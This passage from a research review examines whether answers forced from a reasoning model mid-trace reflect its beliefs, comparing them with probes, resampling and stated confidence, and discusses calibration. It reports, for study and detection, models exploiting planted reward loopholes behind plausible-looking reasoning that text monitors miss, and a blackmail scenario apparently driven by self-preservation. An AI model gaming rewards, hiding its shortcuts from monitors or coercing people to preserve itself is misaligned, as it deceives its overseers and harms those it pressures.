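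Scalena and colleagues' probability covers only the first token of the answer, so they also discarded every trace in which a different answer at any cut began with the same token as the final answer. About 9% of traces had such a collision. The rate was around 11 or 12% on MATH-500, which has many LaTeX answers, and close to 1% or less on GPQA, where the answers are option letters. For gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on AIME 2025, it was 56.7%. A model that tries many numbers has more chances of a collision, so this filter probably removes the least settled traces most often.

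Even in the remaining traces, the answer was usually not settled at the start. Judging from the group sizes in Scalena and colleagues' analysis of trace length, 89% of those from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500 contained at least one forced answer that differed from the final one. Only 41% contained such an answer with a probability above the threshold, which lay halfway between the values without reasoning and with full reasoning. More than half of the traces with a changed answer therefore had only low-probability alternatives, as expected if many early answers were placeholders. The high-probability alternatives look more like real hypotheses, because traces that contained them were more than twice as long on average and different traces for the same problem tended to include the same ones.

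For free-response mathematics, there is a strong case that answers forced early in the trace are placeholders, and a claim that the model has "decided" by then is hard to defend from the top answer alone. For multiple-choice questions and tool choices, the model often gives its final answer from the start. These trajectories cannot show whether that answer is a decision or only the most likely reply when the model is forced to answer, because every measurement in them comes from interrupting the reasoning.

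### Answers the model was not about to give

In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that a model often keeps reasoning after an inserted end-of-thinking marker, which is supposed to put it into the state in which it normally answers. They let four models generate freely after a marker inserted by DEER or by an agreement rule, with no prefix forcing an answer. Many replies contained more reasoning and then a second marker before the real answer. With DEER, this happened in 33.9% of cases for QwQ-32B and 16.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, averaged over five benchmarks. It was rare in the other two models (2.2% and 1.3%).

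For the 14-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a second marker never appeared when the model had ended its reasoning on its own. After a forced stop, the marker appeared more often when the cut had removed more of the reasoning, reaching about 40% of the time when at least nine-tenths was removed. The extra text resembled ordinary reasoning and often included "Wait". Its length correlated with the length of the removed reasoning (0.67).

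DEER inserts the marker only when the trial answer has a high probability, so these models often had more reasoning to do even after reaching a high-probability answer. The extra reasoning also seems to have helped. Koh and colleagues made the 14-billion-parameter model attend more strongly to the marker, which mostly suppressed the continued reasoning. Accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8% on the 99 MATH-500 problems where the model had continued after DEER's stop, but rose from 86.3% to 89.5% on the other 401, so the intervention wasn't harmful in general. Some of the accuracy credited to early stopping may therefore come from reasoning after the supposed stop. Mo and colleagues' version of DEER avoids this because it submits the trial answer directly.

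A forced completion hides whether the model would have kept reasoning, because its prefix leaves no room to continue. Scalena and colleagues call their own suffix a "soft intervention" and acknowledge that it may commit a model to an answer it would have gone on considering. They say their results concern the answer the model would give if forced. This is the first of the four meanings of belief set out earlier, and it is a narrower claim than that the model has finished deciding.

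One check is whether the model would have stopped by itself. For Qwen3 models, which tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, DEER also requires the model to produce the end-of-thinking marker unprompted after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500 and found that stopping when the model wrote the marker gave higher accuracy than stopping when the trial answer had a high probability. The marker still follows an inserted answer, so the model isn't freely choosing to stop, but this does test whether it treats that answer as the end of its reasoning.

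The arrangement of the final prompt also matters. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026) compared two ways of getting an answer from the same stored trace. In the first, called continuation, the trace is in the model's own thinking block and the model answers directly after it, as in most forced completions. In the second, the model receives the question, the trace and then the evidence as ordinary text, in a separate call with thinking switched off.

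To test whether the answer followed the reasoning trace or the current evidence, the researchers edited a passage so that it supported a different answer, had the model reason from one version, and gave it the other version when it answered. On questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two passages, gpt-oss-20b followed the current evidence in 24.0% of conflicts when it continued the trace and in 78.0% when it answered in a separate call. Across three models and two sets of questions, the separate call raised this rate by 29.9 to 60.6 percentage points. Removing the trace reduced accuracy by about the same amount in both arrangements, so the increase doesn't come from the model ignoring the trace in the separate call.

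In two of the three models, 60 to 91% of the gap closed when Li and colleagues put the trace after the evidence in the separate call, so that it came last as in continuation. For gpt-oss-20b, the order mattered less than the placement of the trace and the instruction. Telling Qwen3-14B to check the trace against the evidence didn't help under continuation. When the model was allowed to reason again, with the old trace labelled as possibly outdated notes, it followed the current evidence 86.6% of the time.

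The traces in these experiments were complete and included their conclusions, so the results are most relevant to forced completions late in a trace, where a model may simply copy the answer it has already written. Li and colleagues found that, for two Qwen3 models, the last line of the trace alone gave accuracy within 2 points of the whole trace. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) found less copying. Deleting every sentence that declared the answer barely reduced the benefit of the reasoning, even when the remaining sentences were shuffled, and when an edit made a wrong answer prominent, the model adopted it only 6 to 8% of the time. The results may differ because the tasks differ. In a question about linked facts, the last line often contains the one name needed to answer, while in other questions the useful information is spread over the text.

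When a trace is cut off in the middle, it may not yet contain a conclusion for the model to repeat, so the prefix, the order of the prompt and the model's habits can affect the answer more. Running Li and colleagues' two arrangements on the same half-finished traces would show how much the arrangement affects the answer. If it changed the answer early in the trace but not later, as Mo and colleagues' two wordings did, the early reading would depend on how the interruption is arranged as well as how it is worded.

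## Comparisons with activation probes, resampling and stated confidence

Researchers can compare a forced answer with other measures taken at the same point in the same trace to find out how much of it comes from the interruption. An activation probe uses the model's internal activations and needs no answer prefix. Resampling lets the model finish its reasoning from that point. Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence, which still interrupts it but relies on what it writes instead of its token probabilities.

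### Activation probes and a monitor that reads the text

Boppana and colleagues used three methods to predict a model's final answer from a partial trace. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on four-option questions from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU with its faulty questions marked.

To force an answer partway through one of R1's traces, the researchers closed the reasoning and began a structured reply that stopped just before the answer letter. They chose the wording that most often made the model name a letter immediately. Their activation probe took one layer's activations at every token up to the cut and learned which tokens to weight most heavily. They trained it on MMLU-Redux to predict the model's own final answer. As a third method, a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the model seemed to favour, or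 replied "N/A" if it found no preference.

On MMLU-Redux, the forced answers and the activation probe predicted R1's final answer well from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started low and improved together. To express this in one number, Boppana and colleagues measured how fast each method's accuracy rose over successive 5% stretches of the trace, after smoothing the curves, and averaged the difference from the monitor:

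| Model and test | Activation probe vs. monitor | Forced answer vs. monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These figures are differences between the slopes of the two accuracy curves. If forced answers were 15 points more accurate than the monitor throughout a trace, the slopes would be equal and the difference would be zero. The 0.010 for R1 therefore means that the monitor's accuracy rose about as fast as forced-answer accuracy, though the forced answers stayed somewhat more accurate. The contrast between the two tests is also much weaker in GPT-OSS.

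Boppana and colleagues conclude that much of the reasoning on easy questions is "performative", meaning that the model already has its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. However, the size of the gap depends partly on the monitor's instructions, which were to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early and to treat the discussion of an option as neutral. The other two methods always had to pick a letter. A monitor instructed to guess sooner would probably have started higher. The difference between the gaps on the two tests is more convincing than the size of either gap, because the same monitor was used for both.

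The results were less favourable to forced answers in four smaller models, which had learned to reason by training on R1's output. In the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the activation probe was throughout the trace a better predictor of the final answer than forced answers were. In the 14- and 32-billion versions, the two methods were about equally accurate in the first half, but then the forced answers became less accurate.

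That late drop is strange because a trace usually contains more evidence of its final answer as it goes on. Boppana and colleagues suggest that abruptly ending the reasoning puts a small model in a situation it would not have produced itself, and that the forced answer may rely too much on whatever calculation is in progress. In a multiple-choice trace, the model might name the option it is examining. Part of the gap may arise because they reported the layer whose probe did best on the test questions, and in the two larger versions the probes failed at many layers. But choosing a layer can't explain why the forced answers got worse. For these models, the low accuracy of late forced answers looks like a fault in the readout, and a researcher who had only the forced answers could mistake it for real doubt.

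### What agreement with an activation probe proves

An activation probe does not depend on an answer prefix, its wording or a token boundary before the answer, so when it agrees with a forced answer, the prefix alone is unlikely to have produced that answer. Such agreement is useful evidence that the answer is not a placeholder like those Mo and colleagues found in mathematics traces, although Boppana and colleagues tested only option letters.

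It is weaker evidence of a belief, because the probe was trained to predict the model's final answer and the researchers scored the forced answers against that same target. Suppose a model favours B for most of a trace, then makes a slip and answers C. A probe that predicted C from the beginning, perhaps because the model often slips on questions of that type, would score perfectly. A forced answer of B would count as an error, even though it better described what the model favoured at the time. Predicting the final answer makes sense for deciding when to stop reasoning. *Thought calibration* (2025) also compares the model's attempt at each step with its eventual attempt, partly because this doesn't require knowing the correct answer. But two methods can both predict the final answer without either measuring what the model believes at the time.

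Activation probes and forced completions can both combine information that the model has not yet combined itself. A linear classifier given only one token's activations predicted R1's final answer 32% of the time, close to the 28% expected by chance, while the probe that pooled activations across the trace reached 88%. Boppana and colleagues infer that the model updates its answer at particular tokens and doesn't keep it at every one. The probe may instead be assembling pieces of the answer that are spread across the trace. A forced completion can do the same during its added tokens.

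To check that the probe was not solving the questions itself, an identical one was trained on random labels, and it stayed at chance. This control is weak because no classifier, however capable, could learn anything from random labels that would carry over to new questions. Better evidence is that the probe, trained only on MMLU-Redux, predicted R1's final answer 68% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, so what it had learned was not specific to one set of questions.

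In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe gave R1's final answer a probability of at least 90% from beginning to end. Those traces contained 0.020 reversals, realizations or reconsiderations per step, compared with 0.045 in the others, although the probe was not trained to predict these events. This suggests the probe's confidence is related to how the model reasons, but easy questions could produce both high confidence and few such events. Changes in the probe's prediction did not consistently come before or after the moments when the text changed direction, and the results depended on the model, the test and the window size.

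Agreement is more informative when an experimenter changes the model's evidence and both measures respond. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested this with an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. The researchers removed one news article at a time from the prompt, or added a fabricated one, and compared the change in the model's stated probability with the change in an activation probe trained to predict whether forecasts were correct. Over 1,792 cases, the sizes of the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.57, and their directions matched 84% of the time. In 107 cases, removing an article clearly moved the forecast but changed the written reasoning no more than chance would. The directions still matched in 79% of those cases. A shared training target can't easily explain this, because the probe was not trained on pairs of prompts with and without an article. The experiment did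 not use forced answers, but a researcher could remove the same articles and check whether the forced-answer probability also shifts.

### Resampling

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared resampling with forced answers to see which sentences each method identifies as important.

They used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. At every sentence, they made the model answer 100 times by adding "Therefore, the final answer is" and an open answer box. A sentence's forced-answer importance was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of answers just before and just after it. This divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows the more they differ.

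For the resampling measure, they let the model finish 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence there. To test whether the original sentence changed the outcome, they compared the final answers, keeping only the replacements that differed from it in meaning. A replacement with much the same meaning would provide no contrast.

The two methods picked out different sentences. Forced answers changed most after calculations, while final answers depended most on sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work. A plan can determine the final answer long before the model has a result to give, and the calculation that later produces the result may be predictable from the plan.

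One trace shows how this happens. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, with no initial zero. Sentence 13 proposed converting the number to decimal first. Forced answers did not show that this sentence was important, but continuations resampled from there were much more likely to end in 19, even though the model did not finish the conversion and obtain 19 until about sentence 41.

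Bogdan and colleagues regard resampling as the more informative method, and they are right when the goal is to explain a final answer. But the low forced-answer probability for 19 after sentence 13 was still accurate, because the model had a good plan at that point but no result. The evidence is also limited to twenty traces from one model, on problems chosen because the reasoning could go either way. The two methods might agree closely on questions that a model answers from memory.

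In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that a single trace is not enough to interpret a reasoning model, because the text up to any sentence could be followed by a distribution of continuations. They resampled sentences in scenarios where a model resorts to blackmail, apparently to preserve itself, and found that sentences about self-preservation had unusually little effect on what followed. Forced completion would be hard to apply in these scenarios because the outcome is a course of action, not a short answer.

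The main drawback of resampling is the number of tokens it has to generate. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. If each continuation is as long as the text it replaces, 100 continuations from every sentence add up to roughly 30 million tokens for one trace. Forced answers are appealing largely because they need only a few tokens each.

### Forced answers and free answers in forecasting

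*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compares forced answers with the answers a model reaches after reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter forecasting model answered each question ten times with an empty reasoning block, which forced it to answer at once, and ten times after reasoning freely. The 67% agreement mentioned earlier comes from this comparison. Agreement was 64% on a set of questions from late 2025.

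Free answers also vary between runs. In the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the most common answer to a question accounted for at most 66% of runs on average, even at the lowest temperature tested. The forced answer may therefore differ from the most common free answer no more often than another free run would, although the larger model could be more consistent than the smaller one.

The study also reports a correlation of 0.98 between the forced-answer probabilities and the frequencies of answers sampled with the reasoning block empty. This confirms that the probabilities accurately describe how the model answers when forced. Because both quantities come from the same forced condition, the correlation isn't evidence about the answers the model would give freely.

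Reasoning raised the probability of the leading answer on 67% of questions. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and ended with the same wrong answer as the most probable one 72% of the time. The paper concludes that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins. That fairly describes this model on this task, where reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test set. But the forced answers were taken before any reasoning, so the results can't show how closely a forced answer taken halfway through a trace would match the final answer.

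### Does the probability equal the average of later ones?

Coherence over time, the requirement that a probability equal the average of later ones, connects forced answers with resampling. A sequence of probabilities that meets it is called a martingale. A model can become certain and still meet this requirement. Suppose "12" has a probability of 0.60 and "7" has 0.40, and every continuation ends in complete certainty, 60% of them in "12" and 40% in "7". The probability of whichever answer is leading always rises from 0.60 to 1, yet the later probabilities of "12" still average 0.60. The rising certainty in the forecasting study is therefore not a violation by itself. The 72% is not a violation either if those wrong answers already had an average probability of about 0.72 before the reasoning, but it would be if they had averaged 0.40.

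Forcing an answer at the end of a trace usually gives the model's final answer a probability close to 1. Averaged over many continuations, the last forced probability of a given answer is therefore nearly the same as the share of continuations that end in it. If forced-answer probabilities were coherent in this sense, they would match the resampled frequencies at every earlier cut. In the base-16 problem, they clearly did not match after sentence 13.

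But matching on every question is too strict a standard for a reasoner that has to do calculations. Someone about to multiply 37 by 48 gives 1,776 a tiny probability, even though they will almost certainly arrive at it. This is reasonable, because they can't know the product before working it out. A fairer test pools many questions. The researcher collects all the answers that had a probability near 0.75 at an early cut and checks whether the same answers average 0.75 later. A reasoner can pass this test without foreseeing any particular result.

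*Martingale Score* applies this kind of criterion to forecasting, value-laden questions and reviews of academic papers. It reports widespread violations across models and system prompts, in which a model's later beliefs were consistently predictable from its current one. The paper calls this belief entrenchment, and chain-of-thought reasoning was among the techniques more prone to it. *From Drift to Coherence* uses the same property to define what a model finally believes. If the distribution over answers is a martingale as the model keeps answering, it must converge, and the spread of possible end points can measure the model's uncertainty. That study conditions on a series of the model's own answers, not on a line of reasoning.

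The pooled test on forced-answer probabilities within reasoning traces would take little compute, but no one appears to have published it. One reason to expect the test to fail is that some early answers are placeholders. An early "0" in a mathematics trace usually gives way to another answer, so anyone who knew this could predict that its probability would fall. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the probability of one wording can rise predictably as the notation in a trace becomes fixed. Measuring the probabilities of option letters, or summing over the common wordings of an answer, would remove most of that problem.

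*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests the property on coin tosses and predictions about an invented disease. It points out another requirement, that the model must not be able to tell the data it received from the data it generated. Chat formats that label the two break this condition. For a forced completion, the second reading should come from a continuation with no trace of the first forced answer. The study also compares the model's deviations with those of a true Bayesian reasoner on samples of the same size, because even a coherent reasoner will miss the exact average in a finite sample.

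### Stated confidence

Wagner and Abend prefer asking a model to state its probabilities over reading them from its tokens. Kumaran (2026) tested what such statements predict in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Four models that answer without reasoning took multiple-choice tests. In a separate call, each model was given its answer and rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In another call, it decided whether to give a user the answer or say "I don't know".

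Kumaran compared stated confidence, given as a ten-step rating, with the probability of the chosen option when answering, renormalized over the options and adjusted on separate questions. The option probability separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.80 (0.5 is guessing), compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the ratings. The ratings predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than whether the answer was right, by a median of 0.13, compared with 0.02 for the option probability.

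Whether the option probability or the stated confidence counts as the belief depends on the meaning of "belief" chosen earlier. The option probability is closer to an accurate credence, while the stated confidence is more closely tied to what the model does next. That tie might partly reflect the similarity of the prompts, since the confidence question and the decision both showed the model its previous answer and asked the model to judge it. An activation probe and a forced answer may similarly agree because they share a target.

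Kumaran found some evidence against that explanation in Gemma 4's activations. Activations recorded just after the answer, before any mention of withholding it, predicted whether the model would later withhold it with an AUC of 0.94, but predicted whether it was correct with an AUC of only 0.66. Pushing the activations along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answer. Pushing them along a direction specific to option probability did too, so option probability also reflects something the model uses.

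In reasoning models, the advantage of token probabilities disappeared. For two of the question sets, Kumaran took the probabilities from a forced completion, cutting the trace at 95% of its length and asking for the current answer in a fixed format. On hard questions from SuperGPQA, which mostly have ten options, these probabilities barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.52. Many of those traces had not settled on an option by that point. Reading the probabilities after the full trace raised the AUC only to 0.58, so the timing of the cut was not the only problem. Stated confidence identified correct answers better than token probabilities in four of the seven combinations of reasoning model and test where both measures were available.

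The forecasting study *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found that stated confidence was almost the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions. The paper interprets stated confidence as mostly reflecting how hard the question is. A measure that hardly changes with reasoning would be of little use for tracking a model's belief through a trace.

### Measures that agree until something changes

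Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, followed four measures through the same conversations. A model answered a trivia question, the user sent a follow-up, and the model answered again. Tran recorded the stated confidence, the per-token likelihood of the answer, an activation probe trained to recognize correct first answers and then left unchanged, and P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. These are the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions:

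| Follow-up | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Activation probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Disputes the answer and offers a wrong one | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Disputes the answer and offers the right one | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Asking again added no information and barely changed the answers, yet two of the measures rose, one fell and one stayed the same. When the user offered the right answer, accuracy rose from about 59% to 84.5% while stated confidence fell. Of the four measures, likelihood is the closest to a forced-answer probability, and its rise after repetition fits the result in *The Cost of Reasoning*, where an answer already in the context became more probable without becoming more accurate.

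Before the user pushed a wrong answer, likelihood, the activation probe and P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones almost equally well, with AUCs of about 0.85. Afterwards, the AUC fell to 0.63 for likelihood and 0.65 for the probe, but stayed at 0.86 for P(True). Similar AUCs on the first answers therefore did not show that the three measures were interchangeable.

On this model, the probe's score also rose when a wrong answer survived, by 0.32 on questions the probe had not seen in training. Tran concludes that the probe had come to follow the answer the model was keeping, not the truth. That result held on unseen questions in only one other model. The pattern in the table is also specific to Qwen2.5-7B, although the measures disagreed in the other models too. The conversations were short and the models don't write out long reasoning, so the results show how the measures can behave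 more than how often they behave that way within a reasoning trace.

Tran argues that measures which respond to different interventions can't all estimate a single underlying confidence, but they could if each combines that confidence with a bias of its own, such as likelihood's sensitivity to repetition. Smolin and Wilder's success with one hidden quantity per case concerns which cases a model thinks more likely than others, while Tran's result concerns how the measures change within a case. Both results can hold, since a forced-answer probability could rank questions well and still rise or fall along a trace for reasons other than a change in confidence. Researchers use this probability mainly to follow changes along a trace, so Tran's kind of test is more relevant.

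### A test with planted shortcuts

In all these comparisons, nobody knows independently when the model had its answer. To create a case where this was known, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained small models on mathematics and programming problems with a loophole. In one version of the mathematics task, the correct answer appeared at the start of the problem, disguised as an ID number. In another, the program that checked the answers accepted any negative number.

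The models learned to use the loopholes while writing reasoning that looked legitimate. One problem, about a horse on a chessboard, had a supposed identification number of 0. The model calculated 2 carrots, then gave 0 as the answer. The researchers confirmed which responses relied on a leaked answer by replacing it with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed.

The detection method TRACE cuts the reasoning at several points, forces an answer at each and records how often that answer would earn the reward. For mathematics, it samples five answers at each cut. The area under the curve of these rates is high if the model can earn the reward early in its reasoning, and TRACE flags a response if its area exceeds the average for the model before training. On mathematics problems with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 score close to 1, where 1 means catching every case with no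 false alarms. A 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. On the programming tasks, TRACE scored about 0.6, and a smaller model that read the reasoning scored below 0.1.

This is good evidence that forced answers can reveal an influence on the final answer that doesn't appear in the written reasoning. The researchers established that influence separately by changing the leaked answer, so the result doesn't depend on comparing two readouts that share a target.

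A model can answer early without cheating. R1 could often give its final answer at the start of an MMLU-Redux trace because it knew the fact, and its curve would have looked much like a cheating model's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE suits problems that need extended reasoning, and that multiple-choice questions and a general habit of reasoning too long could both raise the score. TRACE also depends on comparing the trained model with the model before training, which assumes that the earlier model was not already using the loophole.

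Success at detection also doesn't show that the forced answer is a belief about the problem. If a model copies 0 from the prompt, its forced answer shows which answer it will submit, but the model may or may not represent 0 as correct. With the negative-number loophole, any negative number earns the reward, so the forced answers could change from −22 at one cut to −1 at the next and still produce a high score. The model would be consistent only in putting a minus sign in front of its answer.

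## Calibration against correct answers and against the model's own final answer

In the experiments with planted shortcuts, a forced answer could show early what a model would submit, whether or not that answer solved the problem. A claim that forced-answer probabilities are calibrated is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that answers given a probability of 0.80 are correct 80% of the time, or that the model ends on them 80% of the time.

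### One number, two targets

Suppose a researcher cuts ten traces halfway through, and the leading forced answer has a renormalized probability of 0.80 in every one.

| Trace | Forced answer (0.80) | Final answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| 7 | 24 | 24 | 42 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
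| 9 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 14 |

The model's final answer matched the forced answer in eight of the ten traces, so 0.80 is perfectly calibrated as a prediction of the final answer. The forced answer was correct in only five traces, so 0.80 is 30 percentage points too high as a prediction of correctness.

Forced answers could also be right more often than they match the final answer. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that further reasoning turned correct intermediate answers into wrong ones more often than randomness in decoding would explain.

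How far the two rates can differ depends on how often the model ends up wrong. If a forced answer meets one target and misses the other, the final answer must be wrong. Therefore

|share matching the final answer − share correct| ≤ share of final answers that are wrong.

In the table the difference is 0.30, and four of the ten final answers are wrong. On questions a model nearly always gets right, it hardly matters whether the target is the correct answer or the model's own final answer. In Mo and colleagues' MATH-500 data, for example, 186 traces gave the same forced answer at every reading that returned one, and 97.8% of them were correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, where Datta and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 5%, the two rates could be almost unrelated.

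*Thought calibration* defines both targets and explains why correctness is a difficult target for a stopping rule. The model can't answer some questions correctly, so even a rule that never stops early may exceed the promised error rate. Matching the final answer is always possible, because the last forced answer can be the final answer itself. But a rule built on that target counts stopping at a wrong answer as a success if the model would have given the same answer at the end.

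Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, separate the targets further. They trained a network to read the hidden vectors that two small models reason in instead of text. The network predicted whether the model would be correct if it stopped at that point, whether it would be correct if it continued, and which of four candidate answers it would finally give. *CALIBER* (2026) makes a similar distinction for stated confidence, where the target before reasoning is how often the model solves the question and the target afterwards is whether its particular answer is correct.

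### The 2022 result and its conditions

Much of the trust in answer probabilities goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The paper tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on BIG Bench, a large collection of tests, and on several other multiple-choice sets. The models assigned a probability to each lettered option. For the largest models, these probabilities agreed well with how often each option was right, even on LogiQA, which was hard for the models. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

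The result depended on the question format. Kadavath and colleagues call it crucial that the model sees the options, since otherwise "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability of the same answer. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell and calibration became much worse. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and worked examples didn't help. They point out that choosing among concrete options only requires comparing them, while "none of the above" requires judging whether each one is actually right. A forced completion with a fixed list of answers only requires the comparison.

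The models were also well calibrated when asked whether a proposed answer was true or false, except that the largest model was overconfident when its probabilities were near 0 or 1. Stopping rules such as DEER use thresholds of about 0.95 or higher, close to the range where this overconfidence appeared.

### What later training does to calibration

Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied base models, which have learned only to predict text. They also tested a model trained further on human preferences, and its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated. Later studies found similar miscalibration in newer models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and the expected calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the chat format added another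 2.7 points of error. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found overconfidence on MMLU after instruction tuning in several model families, whatever instruction data their developers had used. Label smoothing, which gives the wrong tokens a small share of the training target, reduced the error with almost no loss of accuracy.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) partly blames poor calibration on how developers score models. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better policy. The paper also cites a finding that tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. A forced completion normally leaves the reasoning trace in the model's own turn, so this effect could raise the measured probability of an answer once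 the trace has mentioned it.

Reasoning can make calibration worse even without this extra training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models of all sizes were well calibrated when they answered mathematics questions immediately, but underconfident when they reasoned first. It measured calibration after grouping answers with the same meaning. The 2022 result is therefore weak evidence about the calibration of forced answers from a modern reasoning model, which has had further training and is partway through a trace.

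### When the prompt gives the probability

Calibration studies usually need many questions, because a single answer is either right or wrong. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, avoided this need by writing prompts that each imply a correct probability. In one, someone draws a marble blindly from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model fills in its colour. "Red" should get a probability of 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

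Twelve models were tested on marble problems, on short stories with the same structure, and on drawing a whole number uniformly from a range. The probabilities of variants with different capitals and spaces were added together, so these differences can't explain the errors. For the marbles and the stories, a crude rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous option came closer to the right probabilities than any model did.

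Instruction tuning generally raised the total probability of the valid options but concentrated too much of it on one. On the marble problems, where the correct distributions had an average entropy of only 0.81 bits, it cut the entropy by an average of 0.50 bits. Irrelevant details also affected the model's preferences. When purple was listed first and white second, GPT-4o-mini favoured purple for all 100 pairs of numbers.

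One could object that a model might represent the odds correctly and still write "red", because the next word of a story isn't a report of a probability. The ideal guesser in Wagner and Abend's coin example likewise always says "heads". Lovering and colleagues weakened this objection by instructing the tuned models to match their outputs to the numbers in the prompt. The models still failed, though this doesn't show whether they lacked the right odds or couldn't turn them into token probabilities. Either way, a one-marble difference can produce a reading of 0.997.

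### How a low calibration error can mislead

Take 200 questions, of which 100 are easy and 100 are hard. A model gets 95 of the easy ones and 45 of the hard ones right, for an overall accuracy of 70%. Here are two ways it could assign confidence:

| Confidence on easy / hard questions | ECE | AUC | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

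The first row is the uninformative case described earlier, in which a model gets a perfect ECE by assigning every question a probability equal to its average accuracy. The second row has a worse ECE, but its probabilities show which answers to check.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence produces a deceptively low ECE whenever accuracy is high, and that ECE depends on the number of groups the predictions are divided into. ECE also depends on which predictions are included. Kadavath and colleagues' calibration charts include every option, but their ECE for multiple-choice questions includes only the most probable one. Including the other options would add many easy predictions near zero and could lower the average error.

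Pooling forced completions from different points of a trace can also hide miscalibration. If readings of 0.80 are right 60% of the time early on and 100% of the time near the end, an equal mixture is right 80% of the time. The pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is then zero, although the readings are off by 20 points at both stages.

### Calibration along a trace

Reasoning models are often poorly calibrated even after they finish reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compared models' confidence with their accuracy at filling gaps in proofs and found no model well calibrated overall. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the better calibrated, but its confidence and accuracy still differed by 0.22 in its worst confidence group.

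Evidence from the middle of a trace is scarcer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) called for benchmarks of calibration at intermediate steps, but much of the work since has not measured forced answers. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), for instance, compares confidence before, during and after reasoning, but calculates it from the probabilities of the tokens in the prompt and the trace.

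*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (Zhao, 2026) reports the calibration error at each step of Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning on 300 school arithmetic problems. The error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth, but this is weak evidence that calibration gets worse as reasoning continues, because the error depends on how confidence is scaled. Zhao's confidence is a rescaled average of the log-probabilities of the tokens in each step. At the first step it was between 0.802 and 0.818 for every problem, and the model solved 63% of the problems, so the error of 0.186 is little more than the difference between 0.81 and 0.63. A different rescaling, which put confidence between 0.475 and 0.500 for every problem, reduced the error to 0.133 without changing the order of the problems.

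The later rise in calibration error may come mostly from a change in which problems remain. The measurement at step eight includes only traces with at least eight steps, and shorter traces were somewhat more accurate in this experiment. If confidence stays near 0.81, an error of 0.312 implies an accuracy of about 50% among the long traces. A fair comparison would use the same questions at every cut.

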